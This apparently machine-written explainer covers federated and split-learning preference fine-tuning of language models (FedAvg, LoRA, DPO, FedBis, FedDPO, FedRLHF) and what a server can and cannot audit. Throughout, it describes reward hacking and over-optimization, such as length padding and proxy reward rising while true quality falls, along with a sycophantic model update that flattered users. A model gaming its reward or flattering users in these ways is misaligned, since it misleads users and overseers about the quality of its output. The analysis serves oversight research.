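# Federated and split-learning fine-tuning of language models: what the server can and cannot oversee

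## How does fine-tuning work when the data stay with the clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many separate parties that hold them. Each party, or client, might be a phone or a hospital. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers, or weights, as an update. A central computer, the server, combines the updates and sends out the improved model. This cycle, called a round, then repeats. Google researchers proposed the method in 2016 with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, and it has since spread to large language models. It appeals there because the best record of what people want from an assistant is what they ask it and which answers they like, and many people would rather not hand that record to a company.

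The same arrangement takes away the provider's usual way of finding out what its model has picked up, which is to read.

### What ordinary fine-tuning lets a provider check

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows and shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

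When prompts, responses and ratings are all stored on the provider's own machines, its staff can inspect any of them. They can read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts. They can audit the labels, for instance by having a second person compare the same two answers and counting how often the verdicts agree. They can also sort outputs by reward and check whether the highest-scoring ones are good, which is probably the most direct test for a faulty reward.

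OpenAI's investigation of a minor quirk in its models shows what this kind of access makes possible, because every step needed the text. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that user complaints about an overfamiliar tone prompted the search, rather than a collapsing test score or a jump in a training metric. Staff counted words in real traffic and found that one optional personality, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Staff also searched the fine-tuning data for a later model and found many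 more mentions of the creatures.

The sycophancy episode was more serious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated evaluations had generally looked good before the launch, as had a small user trial, but some expert testers who had talked to the model at length reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. In both episodes people who read the answers noticed something wrong that the metrics had not shown, which is a concern for anyone planning to train with metrics alone.

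### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights, *w*<sub>t</sub>. Each chosen client *k* makes one or more training passes over its own *n*<sub>k</sub> examples and ends up with slightly different weights, which it returns. The server then takes a mean in which a client with more examples counts for more:

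$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. The result is the new global model.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1.00, and two clinics train it. The larger clinic has 300 examples, and its training moves the weight to 1.40. The smaller has 100 examples and moves it to 0.60. The server averages the two results in proportion to the number of examples, which gives 0.75 × 1.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 1.20. The global weight rises even though the smaller clinic's data pushed it down. A real system does this calculation for millions of weights.

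FedAvg averages the models that clients train, and it relies on every client starting each round from the same global model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result performed badly. When both networks started from the same weights and trained on different data, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone.

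With this algorithm, the server needs no raw data and can discard each update after using it. McMahan and colleagues presented this as an application of data minimization, the principle of collecting only what a task requires. They also wrote that clients must still trust the server to some extent.

### Why clients send adapters and not whole models

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, call federated fine-tuning of a whole language model impractical, chiefly because of what it costs to transmit and to train locally. Clients therefore usually train an adapter, most often by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes an existing weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and learns a small addition to it:

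$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W*<sub>0</sub> has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output before training. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method reduced the file saved by each fine-tuning run from 350 GB to 35 MB.

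Sending only the adapter makes it practical for a phone to take part. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured about 9 MB of traffic per client in each direction per round for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The whole model at the same precision would be about 4.4 GB. At 1 MB per second, which McMahan and colleagues took as a typical ceiling for upload speed, the adapter takes about nine seconds to upload and the full model takes more than an hour.

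How much this reduces quality depends on the task. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a long series of centralized experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size, provided the adapter was not confined to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. LoRA did worse when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and in some runs also when each training step used a large batch of examples, even on a small dataset. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) cites a federated comparison in which LoRA reached similar accuracy with 5% of the communication. It also cites an image classifier whose accuracy dropped from 92% to 88% with another kind of adapter.

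Thinking Machines estimated that reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies about 320,000 bits of information, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. By the same arithmetic, I expect a small adapter to be large enough to learn unwanted behavior too.

Averaging adapters also introduces an error that averaging whole models does not. If one client's *B* and *A* are the single numbers 1 and 1, and another's are 3 and 3, their products are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. Averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. Franklin notes that the error grows as clients differ more. Some protocols avoid it by freezing *A* and training only *B*, while others have the server combine the products rather than the factors.

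### Learning from preferences

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one or describing what makes it good. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In centralized training, hired raters or another language model supply the labels, whereas in a federated system users can supply them by choosing between two answers on their phones.

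A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

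The logistic function σ maps a gap of 0 to 50%, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the observed labels become likely. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change none of them, and a single raw score means nothing by itself. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data.

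Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the penalized problem has a known mathematical form, and that one can turn it around to read a reward off the language model itself. That reward is β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>): how much more probable the model in training makes an answer than the frozen starting model does, on a log scale, with β setting the strength of the penalty. With this reward written as *s*(*y*) for an answer *y*, the formula above gives a loss that needs only the pairs, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the other:

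$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO does not generate new text during training, which suits weak devices.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model on text it generates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to one question (64 in that work), and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training makes the answers with positive values more likely. Older methods train a second large network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also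 magnifies small differences, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same four values.

### Reward hacking and bias

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people care about. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. Length is a common example. Raters pick the longer of two answers slightly too often because it looks thorough, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model learns to pad its answers. With GRPO, when all the answers in a group are equally correct, the longest can be reinforced at full strength for a tiny advantage in score. DPO can also teach padding, because its preference pairs contain the same bias toward length.

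*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "over-optimization" for training past the point where real performance starts to get worse while the proxy reward keeps improving. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers this unavoidable in principle as long as the reward is itself a learned model. He describes a centralized experiment from 2022 that shows the effect. Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test is easy to run for anyone who holds all the preferences in one place.

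Bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs, or in whom it serves well, that the task does not call for. A model can be biased without exploiting any flaw, because it may faithfully fit lopsided data. McMahan and colleagues mention that phones take part in training mostly while they are charging, and that speakers of American and British English will probably plug theirs in at different times. A server that ran its training rounds when mostly American phones were charging could produce a keyboard that keeps suggesting American spellings to British users. Bias can also lead to reward hacking, as when training starts to exploit the raters' preference for length, which is a bias in the labels.

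Neither problem requires an attacker or a scheming model. In federated fine-tuning, "covert" means only that the server does not see it happen.

### What the server cannot see, and what it has chosen not to look at

Plain federated averaging keeps raw data on the device but sends each client's update to the server. An update can reveal a good deal about the underlying data, so engineers have added further protections. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The two clinics above would submit 300 × 1.40 = 420 and 100 × 0.60 = 60 in masked form, and the server would see only 480, which it would divide by 400. The sum would not reveal that one clinic had lowered the weight. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one participant can affect what the system releases. In practice, the system clips each contribution to a maximum size and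 adds random noise. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is isolated hardware that hides data from the machine's own operator and can prove to outsiders which program it runs.

Split learning divides the model instead of copying it. The client runs some of the layers and the server runs the others, and they send intermediate results (activations) in one direction and gradients in the other.

People often say that the server in all these systems "cannot see" the data, whether the provider is unable to look or has chosen not to. When a model runs entirely on a phone, the prompts never reach the provider, as Wu and colleagues point out. When prompts pass through the provider's own service and a policy forbids staff to open them, the provider could look but has decided not to. The same distinction applies to updates. With secure aggregation, the server cannot examine one client's contribution.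 Without it, the server holds every adapter separately and could examine each one, even if it chooses to average them and delete them unexamined. The provider normally writes the training program that clients run, so it also decides, within what they will accept, whether that program reports simple statistics such as the average length of the preferred answers. It also has the global model, which it can prompt at any time.

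## Who holds the prompts, outputs and rewards in federated preference learning?

How much a provider can read depends mostly on which part of preference learning the clients do. If they train only a model of what people prefer, the provider can fine-tune the language model on its own machines and read all the prompts, outputs and rewards used there. The provider receives little besides weights if the clients fine-tune the language model themselves.

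### FedBis: clients train a selector and the server does the rest

Wu and colleagues designed FedBis for people who use a language model on their own phones. Each client turns its owner's choices between answers into preference pairs and uses them to train a binary selector, a language model that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. An ordinary reward model scores the two answers separately, so each training step keeps two sets of intermediate results in memory. The selector processes both answers together, so training it takes much less memory. Every pair goes into the training data twice, once in each order, so that the selector does not learn to pick whichever answer comes first.

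The server combines the selectors by federated averaging, and the clients' role ends after the last round. The server then uses its language model to generate several answers to each of its own prompts. It forms every possible pair of answers to a prompt (four answers give six pairs), labels the pairs with the selector, and fine-tunes the language model on the labeled pairs with DPO.

All the text the language model learns from in this last stage is on the provider's machines, so staff can audit it as they would in centralized training.

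The provider cannot check whether the selector learned people's preferences correctly, because the clients' prompts, answers and choices never reach it. Suppose the selector picks long answers too often. The provider can measure this on its own pairs of answers, but it won't know whether people wanted the detail or tapped the longer answer without reading it. A fault may also appear only on the kinds of questions that people keep on their phones, and the provider's own prompts may include nothing similar.

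The server receives each participating client's selector before averaging. Wu and colleagues recognise that the server could infer a client's preferences from its selector, and suggest secure aggregation as a remedy.

### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

Because a single selector would have to serve clients who disagree, FedBiscuit, the extended version of the method, trains several selectors and tries to assign each one to clients with similar preferences. The server cannot compare those preferences directly, so it compares losses, which measure how badly a selector predicts a client's choices.

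Each selector first trains for 50 rounds with randomly drawn clients, which leaves the selectors slightly different. The server then sends all of them to every client. The client tests each selector on held-out preference pairs and reports the average losses. If it reports 0.70, 0.52 and 0.66, it joins the group that trains the second selector, which has the lowest loss. The server keeps the groups equal in size to within one client, so 53 clients would form groups of 18, 18 and 17. When a group is too large, the server moves some of its clients to a selector that suits them less well. It repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds. To save memory and traffic, the selectors share one base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters.

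The selectors label each of the server's pairs by majority vote. The number of selectors must be odd to rule out ties.

In the grouping step, the server receives a short row of losses from each client, which it does not receive in FedBis. Secure aggregation of the updates would not hide these losses, because the server must link each row to a client to assign that client to a group. The row shows which selectors the client's choices resemble. The server could also use it as a crude alarm for clients whose preferences no selector predicts, since they would report a loss of about 0.69 on every selector, the same as random guessing. The row would not show whether such a person has unusual tastes or taps at random.

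### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on public data. For summarization, they used 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset records which worker made each comparison, so they treated each of the 53 workers as a client, holding between one and 12,985 comparisons. For question answering, they took pairs of answers from Reddit, counted the one with more likes as preferred, and divided the 260,814 pairs among 200 simulated clients so that each had its own mix of subjects. They trained the selectors for 500 rounds, with 5 clients per round for summarization and 10 for question answering.

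A separate judge model, Auto-J, then compared the generated summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries that people had written. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, won 67.27% of these comparisons before any preference training. With FedDPO, in which clients fine-tune the language model itself, it won only 49.03%. FedBis raised the figure to 86.69% when the selector was a version of Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters, and FedBiscuit with three such selectors reached 78.45%. The full set of win rates for Gemma-2B depends a good deal on which model serves as the selector:

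| Selector model | One selector (FedBis) | Three selectors (FedBiscuit) | Five selectors (FedBiscuit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | 86.69% | 78.45% | 73.97% |
| Gemma, 2B | 77.34% | 83.81% | 83.12% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 82.56% | 81.90% | 79.31% |

Wu and colleagues think FedDPO did badly because the clients' pairs contained text unlike anything the model would write, whereas the FedBis server trains on the model's own answers. If so, the gap between 49% and 87% reflects whose text the model trained on as well as where the training took place. On a real phone, as they describe it, the model would write the pairs, and FedDPO might do better. The drop also did not recur with the larger LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 76.79% before FedDPO and 77.02% after.

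### Does voting reduce reward hacking?

Wu and colleagues present FedBiscuit as a remedy for both reward hacking and disagreement among clients. They argue that a language model can find answers that one selector wrongly picks, but will have difficulty finding answers that several selectors pick unless those answers are better.

Majority voting weakens this argument, because an answer needs only two votes out of three. The selectors are also not independent, because they start from the same base model and spend their first rounds with clients from the same pool. A fault that most clients share, such as a taste for length, will probably end up in all the selectors, and the vote would then favor answers with that fault. One of the centralized studies that FedBiscuit builds on, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate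 it.

It is unclear from the win rates whether reward hacking was holding FedBis back. If it was, several selectors should have done better than one. With Gemma-2B they did only when Gemma was also the selector, and the pattern was the same with LLaMA-2-7B. In the summarization tests, five selectors never beat three. Wu and colleagues explain that the workers who compared the summaries met from time to time to agree on standards, so their preferences differed little. That explains why grouping didn't help, but protection against hacking should help even when the workers agree.

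The training budget may also have hidden some benefit of voting. In 500 rounds with 5 clients each, clients carry out 2,500 local training runs. FedBis uses all of them to train one selector, while three selectors get about 830 each and five get 500 each, so each voter is less well trained. The question-answering results are no clearer. With the best set of server prompts, FedBis scored 4.58% and three selectors scored 4.03% on Gemma-2B, but on LLaMA-2-7B FedBis scored 5.25% and three selectors scored 5.63%. The reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.3 points.

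A final win rate cannot show over-optimization, which develops during training. Wu and colleagues saved the language model after each pass through the data and reported the best saved version, so a run that peaked early and then collapsed would get the same score as one that stayed at its peak. They do not compare the selectors' approval with the judge's at successive points in training for either method.

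The setup also gives the language model few opportunities to hack the reward. The server has it write all its answers before DPO begins, so it never tries new text on the selectors the way it would in reinforcement learning. This protects FedBis as much as FedBiscuit. The claim that voting reduces reward hacking is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. A provider running FedBiscuit could test it easily, since the prompts, answers, selectors and saved models are all on its server.

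The server could also read the answers. The summarization prompt asked for 50 words or fewer, but for a post about a teenager who changed a light bulb for a man in his nineties, Gemma produced the same 66-word summary under FedBis and FedBiscuit. The summary ends by saying the deed brought a smile to the man's face, which the post does not mention. Gemma had also exceeded the limit before preference training, so the selectors did not cause that, and one invented detail does not prove reward hacking. But a reader would notice the detail at once, while an 86% win rate does not reveal it.

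### FedDPO: clients fine-tune the language model

*OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for federated fine-tuning, introduces FedDPO. Each client already has its own preference pairs. In each round, participating clients train on their pairs for ten steps with the DPO loss, then return their adapters for federated averaging. The reference model stays the same in every round. Clients and the server exchange only about 4.2 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

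Ye and colleagues preferred DPO to reinforcement learning partly because it trains more stably, and debugging or restarting a run takes a lot of resources when the data are spread over many clients. Their experiments had five clients, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds. On HH-RLHF, a public collection of 161,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harm, federated training raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests in a standard test from 16% to 39%. A model trained on a single client's share refused 31%. Ye and colleagues split the data at random, so the clients had similar preferences.

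The server holds the adapters and the final model. It has no prompts, answers or labels, and it does not train on text of its own at a later stage. A preference for padding goes straight into the weights here, whereas in FedBis it would leave traces in the labelled pairs, where somebody might read them.

The server holds the reward in one sense, because it has both the trained model and the reference model and can use them to compute DPO's reward for any text. If it sees individual updates, it can also use one client's adapter to check which of two test answers that client's training made more likely. However, the provider has to come up with the test answers itself, and it has no examples of the text that the clients trained on.

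Developers who hold all their data routinely filter it for quality, toxicity and social bias. Ye and colleagues note that nobody in a federated system can see the whole dataset, so even choosing a filtering cut-off is hard. They also warn that harmful data may not look unusual, since detailed instructions for making a bomb can resemble detailed instructions for building a house. They were writing about malicious clients, but a hospital that had swapped its "preferred" and "rejected" columns by mistake would be just as hard to spot from its adapter's file format or size.

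In a recent variant, the server holds even less. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) describe a method in which the clients and server share a base model, but each client also trains a small private adapter that it never uploads. This suits people with different preferences. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) likewise argues that a single language model cannot satisfy all clients when their preferences conflict. Because the adapters stay with the clients, the provider no longer has the full model that any particular user talks to, and testing the shared base model would miss whatever the private adapter had learned.

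### FedRLHF: clients generate and reward new answers

In FedDPO, the answers exist before training, so a client could at least archive them. Reinforcement learning generates new text at every step. If the client generates that text, the provider never sees the rewarded outputs.

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, describe such a system. The server sends out the current model, which each client uses to generate a batch of outputs. The client collects feedback on them and computes a reward:

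$$R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k$$

Here *R*<sub>k</sub><sup>0</sup> is a reward from the task itself, *H*<sub>k</sub> is the human feedback at client *k*, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The client trains on the combined reward for several steps and sends the total change in weights to the server for averaging. Each client can have its own reward function and doesn't have to disclose it.

Fan and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Under their assumptions, the final model falls short of the best attainable average reward *J* by at most

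$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{max}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of rounds *T* grows, and the second as the number of clients *K* grows. The third, which depends on the largest possible feedback *H*<sub>max</sub>, does not shrink with either. *G* and σ bound the size and noise of the gradients, and *L* and μ describe the shape of the reward function. *J* is the average of the clients' own rewards, so the theorem guarantees progress on that proxy. If the feedback has a flaw, the model with the highest attainable *J* may be one that exploits it.

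*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that carry out tasks inside companies. Each client has a true utility, which it learns about only from outcomes and human feedback, and a local evaluator that estimates it. The agent trains against the evaluator. In such a system, the proxy reward can diverge from the true reward entirely within one client.

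One small FedRLHF experiment shows how an average reward can hide a loss of fluency at one site. Five simulated film-review sites trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for human feedback. Each site's reward was a weighted sum of sentiment and fluency, with the weight on sentiment ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 across sites. Over five rounds, the average reward across sites rose from about 0.52 to 0.68. At the site with the 0.9 weight, sentiment rose the most, but fluency noticeably fell.

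With a weight of 0.9 on sentiment and 0.1 on fluency, a gain of 0.10 in sentiment and a loss of 0.20 in fluency still raise the combined reward by 0.07. That site had prioritized sentiment, so the loss of fluency was arguably a trade-off it had chosen rather than reward hacking. A provider that saw only the updates, or only the average reward, could not have told a chosen trade-off from reward hacking. Fan and colleagues could plot the scores separately because they ran all five clients themselves. They used one random seed, and no human readers checked whether the reviews that the classifier scored highly were any good.

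Other designs give the server back some of the information it would otherwise lose. In *APPA* (2026), the server generates the outputs, and groups of clients score them and send back only rewards. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, clients upload whole reward models, so the server could test each one on its own examples.

### Simulated clients and real ones

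FedBis, FedDPO and FedRLHF were all tested in simulations on public datasets, and none of the three papers reports a trial with live users. Each team could run its clients on a single graphics card. FedBis's summarization test comes closest to real conditions because each client held one real person's judgments, but those people were workers following agreed standards, not users asking private questions on their phones. FedRLHF's other experiment used real film ratings from ten people, but a program generated the feedback from those ratings, and the model only predicted whether someone would like a film. Guo and colleagues still called this stage of federated training underexplored in 2025.

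In a simulation, researchers can inspect every client's data to investigate a puzzling result. The table shows what the server would still have if the clients were real. "Unless summed" means that the server can see individual updates in the plain protocol but not under secure aggregation.

| Design | Prompts | Outputs | Labels or feedback | Reward model | Individual updates | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
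| FedBis | Its own: yes. Clients': no | Its own: yes. Clients': no | Selector's labels: yes. Clients' choices: no | Yes, the shared selector | Yes, unless summed | Yes |
| FedBiscuit | Its own: yes. Clients': no | Its own: yes. Clients': no | Selectors' votes: yes. Clients' choices: no | Yes, every selector | Yes, unless summed; also each client's losses | Yes |
| FedDPO | No | No | No | No separate model, but it can compute DPO's reward for any text | Yes, unless summed | Yes |
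| Personalized FedDPO | No | No | No | Only what the shared base model implies | Shared part: yes, unless summed. Private adapter: no | Shared base only |
| FedRLHF | No | No | No | No, it stays with each client | Yes, unless summed | Yes, the global model |

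## Can a client over-optimize its own reward model unnoticed?

In FedRLHF, each client trains the language model against a reward that never leaves the client. If training goes on too long, the answers get worse while the reward keeps rising, so a log of rewards would suggest improvement to both the client and the server. The evidence for this comes from centralized experiments, in which researchers could measure the true reward alongside the proxy reward used for training.

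### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how over-optimization develops. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model against each proxy, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

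The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant *a* controls the early gains, and *b* controls how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the score. The formula fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

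At the peak the slope is zero. Differentiating gives

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and putting *d*\* back into the curve gives a peak reward of *b* × *d*\*. Because *a*/*b* sits in an exponent, a modest difference between two reward models can move the peak a long way.

The answers selected for one riddle in the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what the proxy was rewarding. Gao and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it selected a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.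 Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the language model keeps adding words after they have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the true score does. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly means choosing lucky ones, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of true reward, but true reward still goes up.

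### Two clients at the same KL divergence

The following numbers are illustrative. Two clients each train until the KL divergence is 25, so *d* = 5, and *a* = 1 for both. The first client's reward model has *b* = 1/3 and the second's has *b* = 1/2. A difference in *b* alone is realistic if one client uses a larger reward model, because Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement-learning runs with one value of *a* for proxy reward models of every size.

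| | First client, *b* = 1/3 | Second client, *b* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 54.6 | 7.4 |
| True reward at the peak | 2.46 | 1.36 |
| True reward at KL = 25 | 2.32, still rising | 0.98, falling |

The second client has already lost more than a quarter of its gain. If both clients continue to a KL divergence of 54.6, the first client's true reward peaks and the second's falls back to its starting value of zero.

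Both clients can report rising proxy reward throughout training. In the experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, and its curve did not bend where the gold score began to fall. The two clients would also report the same KL divergence.

Even an average of the clients' true rewards, which no real server could obtain, would hide the second client's decline. When the second client's true reward peaks, the first client's is 1.81 and the average is 1.59. At KL = 25, the average has risen to 1.65 because the first client has gained more than the second has lost.

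The example treats the clients as two separate training runs, whereas federated training interrupts them with averaging after every round. Gao and colleagues worked out what might happen if training stopped at intervals to collect new preferences and train a new reward model. With *k* equal stages, their curve gains an extra term, *b* × *d* × log *k*. For the second client, four stages would raise true reward from 0.98 to 4.44. They warn that this can hold only up to some number of stages. The later *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold model, found diminishing returns after three iterations for most methods and a small amount of over-optimization remaining after four.

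The benefit comes from fresh labels on the model's current answers, which a federated round does not supply by itself. A client that receives a new global model but keeps its old reward model still trains against the same flaws.

### How much training a client's data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs. More pairs led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same pairs again barely helped. One pass over 2,000 pairs gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different pairs brought it down to 0.655.

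Many clients would fall below that threshold on their own. In Wu and colleagues' data for FedBis, the average client held about 1,750 comparisons for summarization and 1,300 for question answering. A person who made two comparisons a day would need nearly three years to reach 2,000. The threshold may well be lower for newer language models, which start with more knowledge, but a reward model trained on one person's choices will still have very little training data.

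Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model should move from its starting point, given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. In a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain Δ over the starting model obeys

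$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt.

The bound combines two limits. First, a model that stays within *K* of a starting model with no knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2*K*). Second, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others, so a model can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. The expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 log *N*). Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

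If *p* is 1, a generous assumption, a client with 300 comparisons has a data limit of log 601, or 6.4, and one with 30,000 has a limit of 11.0. A hundred times more data raises the greatest possible gain from 3.6σ to 4.7σ.

The experiments support this slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The general shape is therefore more certain than the precise formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

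These experiments chose among up to 8,192 ready-made answers per prompt, or reweighted them, but none trained a language model against the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach its peak, so 6.4 and 11.0 are not safe limits for a reinforcement-learning run. They are mainly useful for comparing clients.

A server that gives every client the same KL limit will therefore probably let the smallest clients over-optimize or stop the largest too early. It could instead set each client's limit according to the logarithm of the number of examples the client holds. Federated averaging already requires clients to report this number, so the server would not need to read any client data. It would first have to find the right scale for these limits on a task where it can measure true reward. This is an inference from centralized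 results, and such a limit would only stop training sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run early, and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

### DPO over-optimizes without a separate reward model

A client that trains with DPO has no reward model to exploit, but its model's answers can deteriorate in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter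 of one pass through the data and then got worse. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well.

A client running DPO would naturally log the training loss and how often the model ranks the preferred answer in a pair first. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between either number and the quality of the summaries, so monitoring them would do little to reveal over-optimization.

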